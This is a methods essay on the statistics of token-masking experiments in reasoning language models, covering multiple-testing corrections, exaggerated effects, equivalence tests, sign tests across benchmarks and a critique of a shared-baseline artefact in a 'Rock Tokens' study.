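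Tarone's correction, which *Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions* (2014) describes, sets such tests aside and corrects only for the rest. *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (2020) gives the rule for the threshold. It is the largest value σ for which

σ × (number of tests whose smallest possible p-value is σ or less) ≤ α.

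Suppose 150 of the 200 tokens can change at most ten problems each, and the other 50 can change many more. The threshold is then 0.05/50 = 0.001, four times Bonferroni's, because none of the 150 can produce a p-value that low. The method in *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (2017) goes further by using the whole distribution of each test's possible p-values, and it rejects every hypothesis that Tarone's does.

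### Significant effects are exaggerated

When power is low, the estimated effects that reach significance are too large on average. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average factor by which significant results overestimate the true effect the exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, and call a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. At 80% power, significant results overestimate the true effect by only 12% on average, and almost none have the wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%.

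Suppose a mask truly lowers accuracy by one point and the standard error is 1.4 points. The result will be significant at the 0.05 level about 11% of the time. A measured change must be at least 2.7 points (1.96 × 1.4) to be significant, so every significant result overstates the size of the effect at least 2.7-fold. We calculate that the average exaggeration is 3.4-fold and that about one significant result in 28 shows an improvement.

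Bonferroni correction makes the exaggeration worse, because only larger measured changes pass. At a threshold of 0.00025, the measured change must be at least 5.2 points, and a true one-point effect would pass in about one screen in 640.

Gelman and Carlin's example is a study of 2,972 Americans in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. The standard error was 3.3 points and the p-value was 0.015. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference was well under one point. Even if the true difference were one point, a significant result from a study of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the effect about eightfold on average.

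The same reasoning applies to the Rock Tokens pillars. If the standard error was 1.2 points, a token needed a measured fall of at least about 2.3 points to reach p < 0.05, and the p-value for "certain" implies a fall of about 3.4. The true effect could be a third of that, or zero. A further experiment that used the measured fall as its estimate of the effect would therefore test too few problems.

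Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, criticises both concepts. He considers Type S errors incoherent because they rule out an effect of exactly zero, and he would rather teach critical effect sizes, the smallest measured effects that can be significant. In a reply printed with the post, Gelman defends the regular use of Type S and M errors, though he rarely uses them in his own applied work because he rarely selects results for significance. A token screen does select results for significance. The 2.7 points above are a critical effect size, so the warning about exaggeration holds on either view.

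Effects measured on a small benchmark can be far too large or have the wrong sign. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) compared ways of choosing which frames of a long video to show a model that answers questions about it. On the first 200 questions, three of four measured effects were 1.6 to 3.8 times as large as on all 900, and the fourth had the opposite sign. Lin had developed the method on those 200 questions, which may explain some of the excess. But the difference between Lin's method and evenly spaced frames also had the opposite sign to the full result in 35.8% of 20,000 random sets of 200 questions.

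With 200 questions, Lin's minimum detectable effects were 8.3 to 10.4 points. Researchers in this field typically report gains of 1 to 5 points.

### "Neutral" does not mean harmless

Jiang and colleagues labelled 193 of their 200 tokens Neutral on MATH-500 and concluded that Rock Tokens contribute negligibly to the model's reasoning. But the screen would miss most two-point effects, so some Neutral tokens could have effects of that size.

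To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test. No test can confirm that an effect is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, but a test can rule out effects large enough to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST). The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would interest her. She then tests whether the true effect is above the lower end of the margin and whether it is below the upper end. She can claim equivalence if both tests are significant at the 0.05 level, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

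The natural margin for the Rock Tokens study is one point in either direction, because Jiang and colleagues treated smaller changes as unimportant. With a standard error of 1.2 points, a 90% interval extends 1.9 points on either side of the measured change, so no token could have passed, even with a measured change of zero.

For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when a mask has no effect, the margin must be about 2.93 standard errors, so a margin of one point requires a standard error of 0.34 points. If 10% of problems are discordant, we calculate that a one-point margin requires about 8,600 problems and a two-point margin about 2,100. A claim that all 193 tokens are harmless is harder to support, because every token must pass the equivalence test.

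*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies the same standard to claims that a compressed model is nearly as good as the original. It commits in advance not to treat a failure to find a difference as equivalence. Whether two methods count as equivalent also depends on the margin chosen. In Lin's comparison on all 900 questions, the 90% interval for the benefit of Lin's method over evenly spaced frames ran from −1.2 to +3.7 points, which shows equivalence within five points but not within three.

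Equivalence is much easier to show for rare tokens, because the effect of masking a token can't exceed the share of normal answers that contain it. If a token appears in none of 500 normal answers to different problems, the 95% upper limit for that share is about 0.6%. The researcher can then rule out a one-point effect on problems of this kind without masking the token.

### Entropy, frequency and noisy effects

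Jiang and colleagues also claim that a token's importance is unrelated to the usual measures of which tokens matter. One such measure is entropy, which is high when the model is undecided between many next tokens. Earlier work on reinforcement learning found that a minority of high-entropy "forking tokens", where the reasoning can branch, account for a disproportionate share of the gains from training. If pillars were forking tokens, masking high-entropy tokens should do more damage.

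Jiang and colleagues correlated the accuracy changes for all 200 tokens with nine measures, including frequency, three kinds of entropy and the disagreement between student and teacher. Across the two benchmarks, all 18 correlations were between -0.075 and +0.075, and every p-value was above 0.30. On MATH-500, the correlation was +0.015 for frequency and +0.063 for the teacher's entropy. They concluded that methods that rank tokens by entropy or loss risk suppressing tokens the model needs.

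The difficulty is that noise in the accuracy changes pulls every correlation toward zero. Each measured change is the true effect plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to entropy, they leave the covariance between entropy and accuracy change as it was, but they increase the spread of the accuracy changes, and a correlation is the covariance divided by both spreads. The result is

r_measured = r_true × √(V_true / (V_true + V_noise)),

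where V_true is the variance of the true effects across tokens and V_noise is the variance of the errors. An error in the shared baseline does not count here, because it shifts all 200 changes equally. With five answers per problem, we estimate that the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.0 points.

Suppose the true effects vary across tokens with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The true effects then account for 0.09/0.90, or 10%, of the variance in the measured effects. The measured correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of that fraction, about 0.32, so a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as about 0.13. With 200 tokens, a correlation must be at least about 0.14 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so the study would probably miss it.

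The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with the teacher's entropy on MATH-500 runs from about −0.08 to 0.20. Under the same assumptions, its upper end corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.6. The measured correlations are weak. We calculate that an equivalence test would exclude values beyond 0.2 in either direction for each of the 18 correlations, although *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* warns that such tests can have the wrong error rate when samples and margins are small. But the measurements are noisy, so the correlations with the true effect could still be strong.

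The choice of candidates may weaken the correlations further. Jiang and colleagues selected tokens with a high product of frequency and loss, so the screen left out most of the range these two measures cover in the full vocabulary.

To check how much of the variation is real, researchers could split their runs in half, calculate each token's accuracy change in each half, and correlate the two sets of 200 changes. If tokens that seem harmful in one half do not tend to seem harmful in the other, the changes are mostly noise, and no measure of importance could predict them.

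### What more power costs

The most direct remedy is to use more problems. A researcher needs about 5,100 problems to detect a two-point effect after correction for 200 tokens, if 10% of problems are discordant. With one answer per problem for each mask, that is about a million answers. Finding thousands of problems of the same kind may be harder than paying for the computation.

Sampling more answers to the same problems is easier but has diminishing returns. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that the standard deviation of its AIME 2024 score was 1.8 points with 16 answers per problem, 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64. At 64 answers, the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about one point, so a screen of 200 tokens could detect effects of about 4.5 points. The masks alone would require 384,000 answers, and the conclusion would apply only to those 30 problems.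 On MATH-500, if question noise makes up a fifth of single-answer variance, the minimum detectable effect after correction would be 3.9 points even with unlimited answers.

All 200 comparisons use the baseline, so extra baseline runs can make every comparison more precise. If the model samples independently and question noise is negligible, giving the baseline 14 times as many runs as each mask lowers the standard error of every comparison by about 27% and adds only about 6% to the computation for the whole screen.

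A researcher can also try to get more information from each answer. Wang points out that a right-or-wrong score yields only one bit after a lot of work by the model, and argues that smaller, harder benchmarks will probably need more. One option is to score the log probability the model gives to the correct answer. Kotawala's formulas also apply to such graded scores, with σ as the standard deviation of their differences.

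To compute this score, the researcher should let the model write its reasoning with the mask on, but she must remove the mask before measuring the probability of the correct answer. Blocking a token raises the probability of every text that does not contain it, so a harmful mask could seem to help if it stayed on. This method eliminates the noise from sampling the final answer but not the noise from sampling the reasoning, which may be larger. The score also differs slightly from accuracy, since a mask may make the model less confident in answers that it still gets right. The method suits mathematics problems with one correct answer better than IFEval, where many texts can satisfy an instruction.

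Testing fewer tokens usually helps the most, because it relaxes the correction and leaves more computation for each remaining token. A screen of 200 tokens on 500 problems, with one answer per problem and 10% of problems discordant, uses 100,000 masked answers and can detect effects of 6.4 points after Bonferroni correction. Testing 20 tokens on 5,000 problems uses the same number of answers and can detect effects of 1.7 points. However, the researcher would have to choose the 20 tokens without using the results she tests them on, and she would miss any real pillar among the other 180.

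## Sign tests for agreement across benchmarks

A researcher who can't find thousands more problems of one kind may still be able to test the same mask on several other benchmarks. If masking "therefore" slightly lowers accuracy on all of them, their agreement is evidence of an effect even when no single drop is statistically significant. The sign test measures the strength of this evidence by treating the direction of the change on each benchmark as one coin toss.

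### One toss per benchmark

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) describes the sign test as a way to compare two classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, on many data sets. In a masking experiment, the test instead compares the model with the mask to the model without it. The sample size is the number of benchmarks, so a benchmark of 12,000 questions and one of 30 contribute one sign each.

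Under the null hypothesis, measured accuracy on each benchmark is as likely to fall as to rise. The calculation is the same as in McNemar's exact test. If accuracy falls on seven of eight benchmarks, the probability of seven or more falls is 9/256, or 0.035, which doubles to a two-sided p-value of 0.070. Published results disagree on the direction of the effect for words such as "wait", so the researcher has no good reason to use the one-sided value for them.

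The results on different benchmarks must be independent. Using both MATH-500 and the full MATH test set, for example, would count some problems twice. A significant result also applies only to the benchmarks tested, unless they resemble a random sample of a wider collection. They usually don't, because researchers tend to choose benchmarks that other people use.

Accuracy is sometimes exactly the same with and without the mask, especially on small benchmarks. One convention is to drop these ties, as McNemar's test drops problems with the same outcome in both conditions. Demšar argues that ties support the null hypothesis and splits them evenly between the two sides, dropping one if their number is odd. The choice can change whether a result is significant at the 0.05 level. In Demšar's example, tuning one setting of a program called C4.5 improved its results on ten of 14 data sets, worsened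 them on two and left two unchanged. We calculate a two-sided p-value of 0.057 if the ties are split (11 of 14) and 0.039 if they are dropped (10 of 12).

Demšar nevertheless reports 11 of 14 as significant at the 0.05 level, using a table of critical values for the two-sided test. The table is too lenient because, for up to 22 data sets, its 0.05 values match a one-sided test. For example, it counts five wins out of five as significant, although the two-sided p-value is 0.0625. Recalculating the p-value avoids this error.

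Demšar argues that the count should include benchmarks where the difference is not significant by itself. Some researchers exclude these because the differences may be due to chance. In his example, one program beats another on each of 1,000 data sets, but never significantly. Chance could explain any one of these results, but hardly all 1,000.

### How many benchmarks the test needs

As in McNemar's exact test, the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, or 2^(1−n), where n is now the number of benchmarks.

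| Benchmarks | p-value if all agree | p-value if one disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.219 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.0039 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 0.021 |
| 13 | 0.00024 | 0.0034 |
| 18 | 0.0000076 | 0.00014 |

A researcher who tests one token needs at least six benchmarks that all agree, or nine if one disagrees. If she screens 200 tokens and applies the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00025, she needs 13 benchmarks in full agreement, or 18 with one exception, and few ablation studies use that many.

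The sign test also has low power. Suppose a mask has an 80% chance of lowering the measured score on each of ten benchmarks. At least nine scores must fall for a significant result, and the probability of that is 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰, or about 38%. Reaching 80% power would take about 20 benchmarks. In a screen of 200 tokens with 13 benchmarks, all 13 scores would have to fall, so the power would be 0.8¹³, or 5.5%.

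Much of the sign test's weakness comes from ignoring the sizes of the changes. A benchmark has an 80% chance of showing a fall when the true fall is 0.84 standard errors. If all ten benchmarks are equally precise, we calculate that a test of the average change would detect an effect of this size about 76% of the time, twice as often as the sign test.

Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes some account of the size of each change. The researcher ranks the changes from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the rises and the ranks of the falls. If the mask has no effect, the two sums should be similar. In the C4.5 example they are 93 and 12. With 14 data sets, the result is significant at the 0.05 level if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so 12 is well below the cutoff. The sign test, with the same treatment of ties, gives a p-value of 0.057,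 which is not significant at that level.

With eight benchmarks and one exception, the Wilcoxon p-value is 0.016 if the exception is the smallest of the eight changes and 0.195 if it is the largest. The sign test gives 0.070 either way. When all the benchmarks agree, the two tests give the same p-value, so five benchmarks are too few for the Wilcoxon test as well.

Ranking differences by size can also mislead when some benchmarks are much noisier than others. One problem on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 percentage points, while a one-point change on MMLU-Pro represents about 120 questions. The Wilcoxon test would rank the one-problem change on AIME higher.

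### Reflection words in two models

Yu and colleagues masked their reflection words, such as "wait" and "hmm", in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters as well as in the 7-billion-parameter model. They tested both models on BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), MMLU-Pro, AIME 2024 and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). As controls, they also masked lists of random words and lists of words matched in frequency to the reflection words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a single attempt, averaged over five runs.

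| Model and benchmark | No mask | Reflection words | Random words | Frequency-matched words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 | 28.5 | 25.7 | 27.5 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6 | 75.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 |
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 | 66.0 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 39.4 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.4 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
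| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 88.4 |

Masking the reflection words raised accuracy in five of the eight cases, for a sign test p-value of 0.73. The Wilcoxon test gives even weaker evidence of a benefit, because the ranks of the rises and the ranks of the falls both add up to 18. Yu and colleagues argue that the benefit of masking is clearer when the model has several attempts at each problem. With 16 attempts, masking helped in six of the eight cases, but the sign test still gives p = 0.29.

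The evidence looks much stronger in the comparison with random words, where masking the reflection words gave higher accuracy than masking the random words in all eight cases (p = 0.008). Yu and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to reflection words and does not come from removing words in general. But masking the random words lowered accuracy in six of the eight cases compared with no mask, so the difference between the two lists may arise mainly because the random words were useful.

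Yu and colleagues used the same random list in all eight cases. Its 35 words include "total", "value", "first", "given" and "result", which a model might well need to explain a solution. If this list happened to contain unusually useful words, masking it would do more harm than masking the reflection words on almost every benchmark. The eight cases can therefore show that masking this list does more harm than masking the reflection list, but not how the reflection list compares with random lists in general.

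The two models are also related, since both were trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. If they always responded to a mask in the same way, the experiment would provide only four independent signs, and p would be 0.125 even with all four in agreement. For a claim about these two models alone, their relationship does not matter, because the answers were sampled separately in each case, and the p-value of 0.008 is valid. It is fragile, however, because one of the signs comes from a difference well within the noise. On MMLU-Pro, the smaller model scored 8.9% with one mask and 8.8% with the other. If that result had gone the other way, the p-value would have been 0.070.

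Using frequency-matched lists partly addresses the objection to the single random list, because they differ from case to case. Masking the reflection words again gave higher accuracy in all eight cases. But the lists overlap heavily (all contain "late" and "near"), so they are not eight independent draws either.

### An average effect, one effect or several

A sign test checks only whether most changes go in the same direction, so it can't detect effects that point in opposite directions. Masking the reflection words could therefore have affected accuracy even though the p-value is 0.73. In the 7B model, accuracy rose by 2.8 points on MMLU-Pro and fell by 1.7 points on GSM8K. Using Wang's rule and assuming that question noise is 20% of single-answer variance, we estimate standard errors of about 0.3 and 0.5 points. Both changes are more than three standard errors from zero, so the mask probably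 helped on MMLU-Pro and hurt on GSM8K.

"The mask affects accuracy across benchmarks" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own test.

The first claim is that the mask changes accuracy on average. The 7B model gained an average of 1.3 points over the four benchmarks, but we estimate a standard error of 1.1 points, so the gain is not significant. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. Giving more weight to the more precise benchmarks would reduce the uncertainty, but the result would then mostly reflect MMLU-Pro. Demšar doubts that averages over unrelated data sets mean much, since an excellent result on one can offset poor results on the rest.

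A second claim is that the mask has an effect on at least one benchmark. The researcher can test this with a Bonferroni correction, checking whether the smallest p-value is at most 0.05/n, where n is the number of benchmarks. In the 7B model, the p-value for the rise on MMLU-Pro is well below this threshold.

The most interesting claim is usually that the effect appears on several benchmarks, and neither of the other two claims implies it. According to Bogomolov and Heller (2023), in *Replicability Across Multiple Studies*, a finding from pooled studies may come entirely from one of them. Similarly, if masking a token severely damages arithmetic and nothing else, the average over ten benchmarks still falls, and a researcher who reports only the average could easily describe the token as important for reasoning in general.

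### Counting benchmarks with partial conjunction tests

In 2008, Benjamini and Heller proposed a test for effects on several benchmarks. Its null hypothesis, the partial conjunction null, is that fewer than u of the n benchmarks show a real effect. Rejecting it supports the claim that at least u benchmarks show one.

The simplest version uses the u-th smallest p-value, p(u):

p(u out of n) = (n − u + 1) × p(u).

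If the null hypothesis is true, at most u − 1 benchmarks have real effects, and their p-values could be arbitrarily small. The test therefore excludes the u − 1 smallest p-values and applies a Bonferroni correction to the remaining n − u + 1, the smallest of which is p(u). For u = 1, this is the ordinary Bonferroni test for an effect on at least one benchmark. For u = n, the multiplier is 1, so the largest p-value must be at most 0.05.

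*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to language tasks. One example compares two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, on seven genres of English text. Mate was more accurate than Redshift in every genre, but the difference was significant in only two, news magazines and newswire.

Dror and colleagues also use a second version, based on Fisher's method of combining p-values. It adds up the logarithms of the p-values from p(u) to p(n), multiplies the sum by −2, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2(n − u + 1) degrees of freedom. Several moderately small p-values can then add up to strong evidence. We calculated both versions from the seven published p-values:

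| u | u-th smallest p-value | Bonferroni version | Fisher version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0046 | 0.032 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.0376 | 0.226 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.0823 | 0.412 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.0912 | 0.365 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.0969 | 0.291 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 0.0979 | 0.196 | 0.083 |
| 7 | 0.1662 | 0.166 | 0.166 |

The researcher starts at u = 1 and increases u until a p-value exceeds 0.05. The Bonferroni version supports an advantage in at least one genre, and the Fisher version supports one in at least five. The probability of overstating the true number of genres with an advantage is at most 5%.

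Fisher's version finds five genres, though only two are individually significant, because the other five p-values are also fairly low. If Mate had a real advantage in at most four genres, at least three of the seven p-values would come from genres without one. Even if those were the three largest, 0.0969, 0.0979 and 0.1662, three such low values would be unlikely to occur together by chance. The method does not show which five genres they are. Dror and colleagues recommend Holm's procedure for that, and here it identifies only news magazines.

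Fisher's version requires independent results. In a simulation with 100 data sets, many of them correlated and none with a real effect, it overstated the number of effects 23.4% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the Bonferroni version. Dror and colleagues treat two data sets as independent if they share no examples and neither is a transformed copy of the other. Most pairs of language-model benchmarks meet that standard.

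Signs alone can also support a claim about several benchmarks. If the reflection list and the random list really differed in at most two of Yu and colleagues' eight cases, the signs in at least six cases would have to agree by chance. The probability of this is at most 2/2⁶, or 0.031, allowing for either direction. Eight wins out of eight are therefore evidence of a real difference in at least three cases, but they don't establish one in all eight.

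A researcher who calls a token a pillar on several benchmarks means that masking it lowers accuracy on all of them. Two-sided p-values do not establish this, because a rise on one benchmark and a fall on another can both be significant. The usual solution is to run the test twice with one-sided p-values, once for falls and once for rises, and double the smaller of the two resulting p-values. Djordjilović, Sofer and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Directional replicability*, prove that the Bonferroni version needs no doubling if u is greater than (n + 1)/2. When u is that large, a few strong effects in one direction leave too few other benchmarks to support a false claim in the opposite direction.

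### No Rock Token is a pillar on both benchmarks

None of the seven Strong Pillars on MATH-500 is among the three on IFEval, and Jiang and colleagues concluded from this that pillars are task-specific. This is weak evidence, because the two sets would probably not overlap even if pillars were not task-specific.

If the two lists were unrelated, we would expect about 0.1 tokens (7 × 3/200) to appear on both, and we calculate a 90% chance of no overlap. We would also expect no overlap if all ten pillars were false findings, or if they were real but specific to one benchmark.

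Tokens that matter on both benchmarks could also easily be missed. A token with a true effect of two points on each benchmark has about a 40% chance of reaching p < 0.05 on each, and so about a 16% chance on both. Even if ten of the 200 tokens had such effects, the lists would have no token in common about 17% of the time.

Formal tests of replication face the same difficulty. For two benchmarks, the partial conjunction p-value is the larger of the two p-values. *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies* (2025) reports a steep loss of power when a claim must hold in every study. In its results, power falls rapidly to zero as the number of candidates grows. In a screen of 200 tokens, Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of 0.00025 or less on both benchmarks. *Discovering findings that replicate from a primary study of high dimension* (2012) reports a similar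 problem with applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the larger p-value, and proposes using one study to select candidates and the other to test them.

*Uniformly Improved Adaptive Filtering Procedures for Replicability Testing with FWER Control* (Tran, 2026) describes and refines another remedy, AdaFilter. A token can't matter on both benchmarks unless it matters on at least one, so AdaFilter sets aside tokens without a small p-value on either and corrects only for the rest. With 200 useless tokens and two benchmarks, we estimate that the threshold would rise from 0.00025 to about 0.011. However, the guarantee requires independent tests, and the shared baselines in the Rock Tokens study violate that condition. AdaFilter's threshold also never exceeds 0.05, so it can't help a study in which no token reaches 0.05 on both benchmarks.

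To show that a token's importance depends on the task, a researcher must directly compare its effects on the two benchmarks. A significant fall on one and a non-significant fall on the other do not establish a difference. The p-value for "certain" on MATH-500 implies a fall of about 3.4 points. If masking "certain" lowered IFEval accuracy by one point, the falls would differ by 2.4 points. With a standard error of about 1.2 points on each benchmark, the difference would have a standard error of 1.7 points, giving p = 0.16.

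A correlation between the accuracy changes on MATH-500 and IFEval would use all 200 tokens instead of ten. If the same tokens tend to matter on both benchmarks, the correlation should be positive, although noise would pull it towards zero. A correlation near zero would support the claim of task-specific pillars only if repeated runs on the same benchmark gave clearly correlated results.

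## When all the significant effects point the same way

A researcher can also apply the sign test across tokens instead of benchmarks, and Jiang and colleagues base their main conclusion about pillars on this version. None of their 200 candidates had a significant effect after correction, but all ten results that were significant before correction were drops in accuracy. They argue that chance would have produced both drops and gains, so some of the ten must be real.

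### Ten tosses of a coin

Their argument has four steps:

1. No token is significant after Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction, so any one of the ten could be a false finding.
2. If all ten are false findings, the direction of each is like the toss of a fair coin, and the tosses are independent.
3. Ten fair coins all land on the same side with probability 2 × 2⁻¹⁰ = 0.00195.
4. This is too unlikely to accept, so at least some Rock Tokens are causally necessary when the model writes its answers.

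In one place Jiang and colleagues give the probability as 2⁻¹⁰ and round it to 0.002. In fact 2⁻¹⁰ is 0.00098, the chance of ten drops, and the two-sided value of 0.00195 also allows for ten gains. They apply the same test to parts of the data:

| Findings | Drops | Gains | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both benchmarks | 10 | 0 | 0.00195 |
| MATH-500 alone | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| IFEval alone | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
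| The 100 highest-ranking candidates, both benchmarks | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |

IFEval could not have given a significant result on its own, because the p-value from three coin tosses is never below 0.25. The last row is a check on the choice of candidates, since the ranking was less reproducible beyond the first 100.

The number of tokens screened does not undermine the argument. If step 2 holds, a screen of 2,000 useless tokens produces more false findings than a screen of 200, but they still divide evenly between drops and gains. The split is tested only once, so the test needs no correction for the 200 candidates. It also uses the agreement between the ten results, which the Bonferroni correction does not. Jiang and colleagues are careful to call the ten tokens exploratory candidates and to claim only that some of them matter, without saying which.

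Everything therefore depends on step 2.

### The missing gains

The results give a reason to doubt that the tosses were independent. Suppose all ten pillars are real. The screen also included 390 other tests, 193 on MATH-500 and 197 on IFEval. If these tokens have no effect, each test has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant gain, so we should expect nearly ten gains, but there are none. If the tests were independent, the probability of finding none would be 0.975³⁹⁰, or about 0.00005.

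Real pillars would explain the ten drops but not the absence of gains, which is much more surprising than the ten-to-zero split that Jiang and colleagues set out to explain.

Jiang and colleagues' bootstrap may have been far stricter than its nominal 5% level. False findings would then be rare in both directions, and the ten drops would be stronger evidence than they look. But they themselves expect about ten false findings per benchmark, and nothing in their description suggests such a strict test. A simpler explanation is that something shifted most of the 200 accuracy changes downwards together.

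### One lucky baseline

A shared baseline that is too high by chance would do this, because it makes every mask look more harmful than it is.

Medical statisticians know this problem from trials that compare several treatments with one control group. In *Recommendations on multiple testing adjustment in multi-arm trials with a shared control group*, Howard, Brown and colleagues (2018) considered two ineffective treatments, with groups of equal size and each test at the 0.05 level. They calculated that the chance of both treatments giving a false positive is 0.0025 with separate control groups and 0.0093 with a shared one. We calculate from their figures that when both results are false positives, they point the same way about 99% of the time with a shared control group, compared with 50% with separate ones.

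We worked out what a shared baseline does to a screen of 200 tokens, under these assumptions:

- No token has any effect.
- The baseline and each masked accuracy average the same number of runs.
- The model samples every run independently, and the errors are roughly normal.
- The researcher compares all 200 tokens with the same baseline, using a two-sided test at the 0.05 level.

If each accuracy has a standard error of s, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of √2 × s, so a change is significant if it is larger than 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. Suppose the baseline is too high by s. Ablating a useless token then produces a significant drop if the accuracy measured after ablation is more than 1.77s too low by chance, which has a probability of 0.038. For a significant gain, that accuracy would have to be more than 3.77s too high, which has a probability of 0.00008. Among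 200 useless tokens, the expected counts are therefore about 7.6 significant drops and 0.02 significant gains.

| Baseline error | Chance of a baseline at least this high | Expected drops | Expected gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5s too high | 31% | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 1s too high | 16% | 7.6 | 0.02 |
| 1.5s too high | 7% | 20 | 0.002 |
| 2s too high | 2% | 44 | 0.0002 |

If the baseline is too low, the numbers are the same but with drops and gains swapped. A single screen therefore usually has either very few false findings or a one-sided batch of them.

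The errors in the table are small. By Wang's rule for the total noise, s is about 0.6 percentage points on MATH-500 if each accuracy averages five runs. A baseline 1s too high would be 0.750 when the model's true accuracy was 0.744, a difference of three problems in 500. About one baseline in six is at least that much too high. A baseline 1s too high would produce about the seven drops seen on MATH-500, and one a little over 0.5s too high would produce about the three seen on IFEval.

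### Two baselines, two tosses

The two benchmarks have separate baselines, whose errors are independent. The chance that both err in the same direction is one half.

To see how this affects the p-value, we considered screens of useless tokens that by chance produce seven findings on one benchmark and three on the other. Under the assumptions above, the seven all point the same way about 95% of the time, and the three about 79% of the time. When both happen, the two groups point in the same direction half the time. All ten findings therefore point the same way in about 37% of these screens, rather than the 0.2% that Jiang and colleagues calculated. For the six findings among the 100 highest-ranking candidates, the figure is about 42% instead of 3.1%.

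The ten results are much more like two independent coin tosses than ten. Testing only the highest-ranking candidates doesn't help, because they use the same two baselines as the rest.

A shared baseline also explains the missing gains. We calculate that when no token has any effect, about a quarter of such pairs of screens have no significant gain on either benchmark.

These figures apply only if all the candidates on a benchmark shared one baseline measurement. Jiang and colleagues report a single baseline accuracy for each benchmark but don't say whether they sampled the unmasked model again for each token. If they did, the baseline errors are independent and 0.00195 is the right p-value for the split. But the probability of 0.00005 for the missing gains would then apply too, and they would need another explanation.

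### Slight harm from masking any word

A mask might do a little harm whichever token it blocks. Whenever the model would have written the blocked token, it has to write a less probable one instead, and this will occasionally spoil an answer.

If every mask lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, the 200 changes would shift exactly as they would if the baseline were 0.6 points too high, so the screen can't distinguish the two cases. If masking did cause this general harm, the ten tokens would help the model, but so would the other candidates. The ten would stand out because their runs were the unluckiest, not because the model's reasoning depended on them more than on the others.

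The evidence is mixed on whether suppressing tokens generally does harm. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, suppressing a random selection of non-thinking tokens had little effect. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) lowered the scores of eight common expressions, including "wait", "however", "but" and "okay", without banning them. Accuracy on MATH-500 stayed about the same at all five levels of difficulty, and the answers became roughly 1,000 tokens shorter. However, Yu and colleagues found that masking random words lowered accuracy in six of their eight cases.

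The two reassuring results do not rule out a harm of 0.6 points, which is three problems on MATH-500. A drop that small could easily look like "little effect" on a graph of accuracies. If the random tokens came from the whole vocabulary, most would also be so rare that masking them could hardly change anything.

For the same reason, general harm is a plausible explanation for a common word such as "Do", but a less plausible one for "arms", which probably appears in few solutions to mathematics problems.

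### A definition that may favour drops

Jiang and colleagues' definition of a pillar might also produce more drops than gains. In the appendix, they measure the accuracy change from masking the token alone and from masking its surrounding window, then apply the −0.01 threshold to the lower of the two.

For gains, the appendix defines Strong Stumbling Blocks only by "symmetric thresholds" at +0.01. If this means that the higher of the two changes must reach +0.01, a token has two chances to count as a drop and two to count as a gain, so the definition is fair. But if the rule still uses the lower change, both changes must be gains for a token to qualify. If the tests are independent, we calculate that 200 useless tokens would then produce about 9.9 drops and 0.1 gains, and ten findings would all be drops about 88% of the time. The two changes for one token are probably correlated, which would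 reduce the imbalance.

This explanation may not apply to the ten pillars. The study's plot of the 200 results shows the effect of masking each token alone and marks the pillars. The expected number of false findings, ten, is also based on one test per token. Both suggest that Jiang and colleagues counted pillars by the token-level test. If any of the ten qualified through the window test, though, the drop could be due to another token in the window.

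### Where the other candidates lie

Jiang and colleagues could check for a common shift without running the model again. If most candidates have no effect, the median change should be close to zero when the baseline is accurate and about −0.6 points when the baseline is 0.6 points too high. We estimate that chance differences between the masked runs would move the median by only about 0.05 points, so a shift of 0.6 points would be easy to detect.

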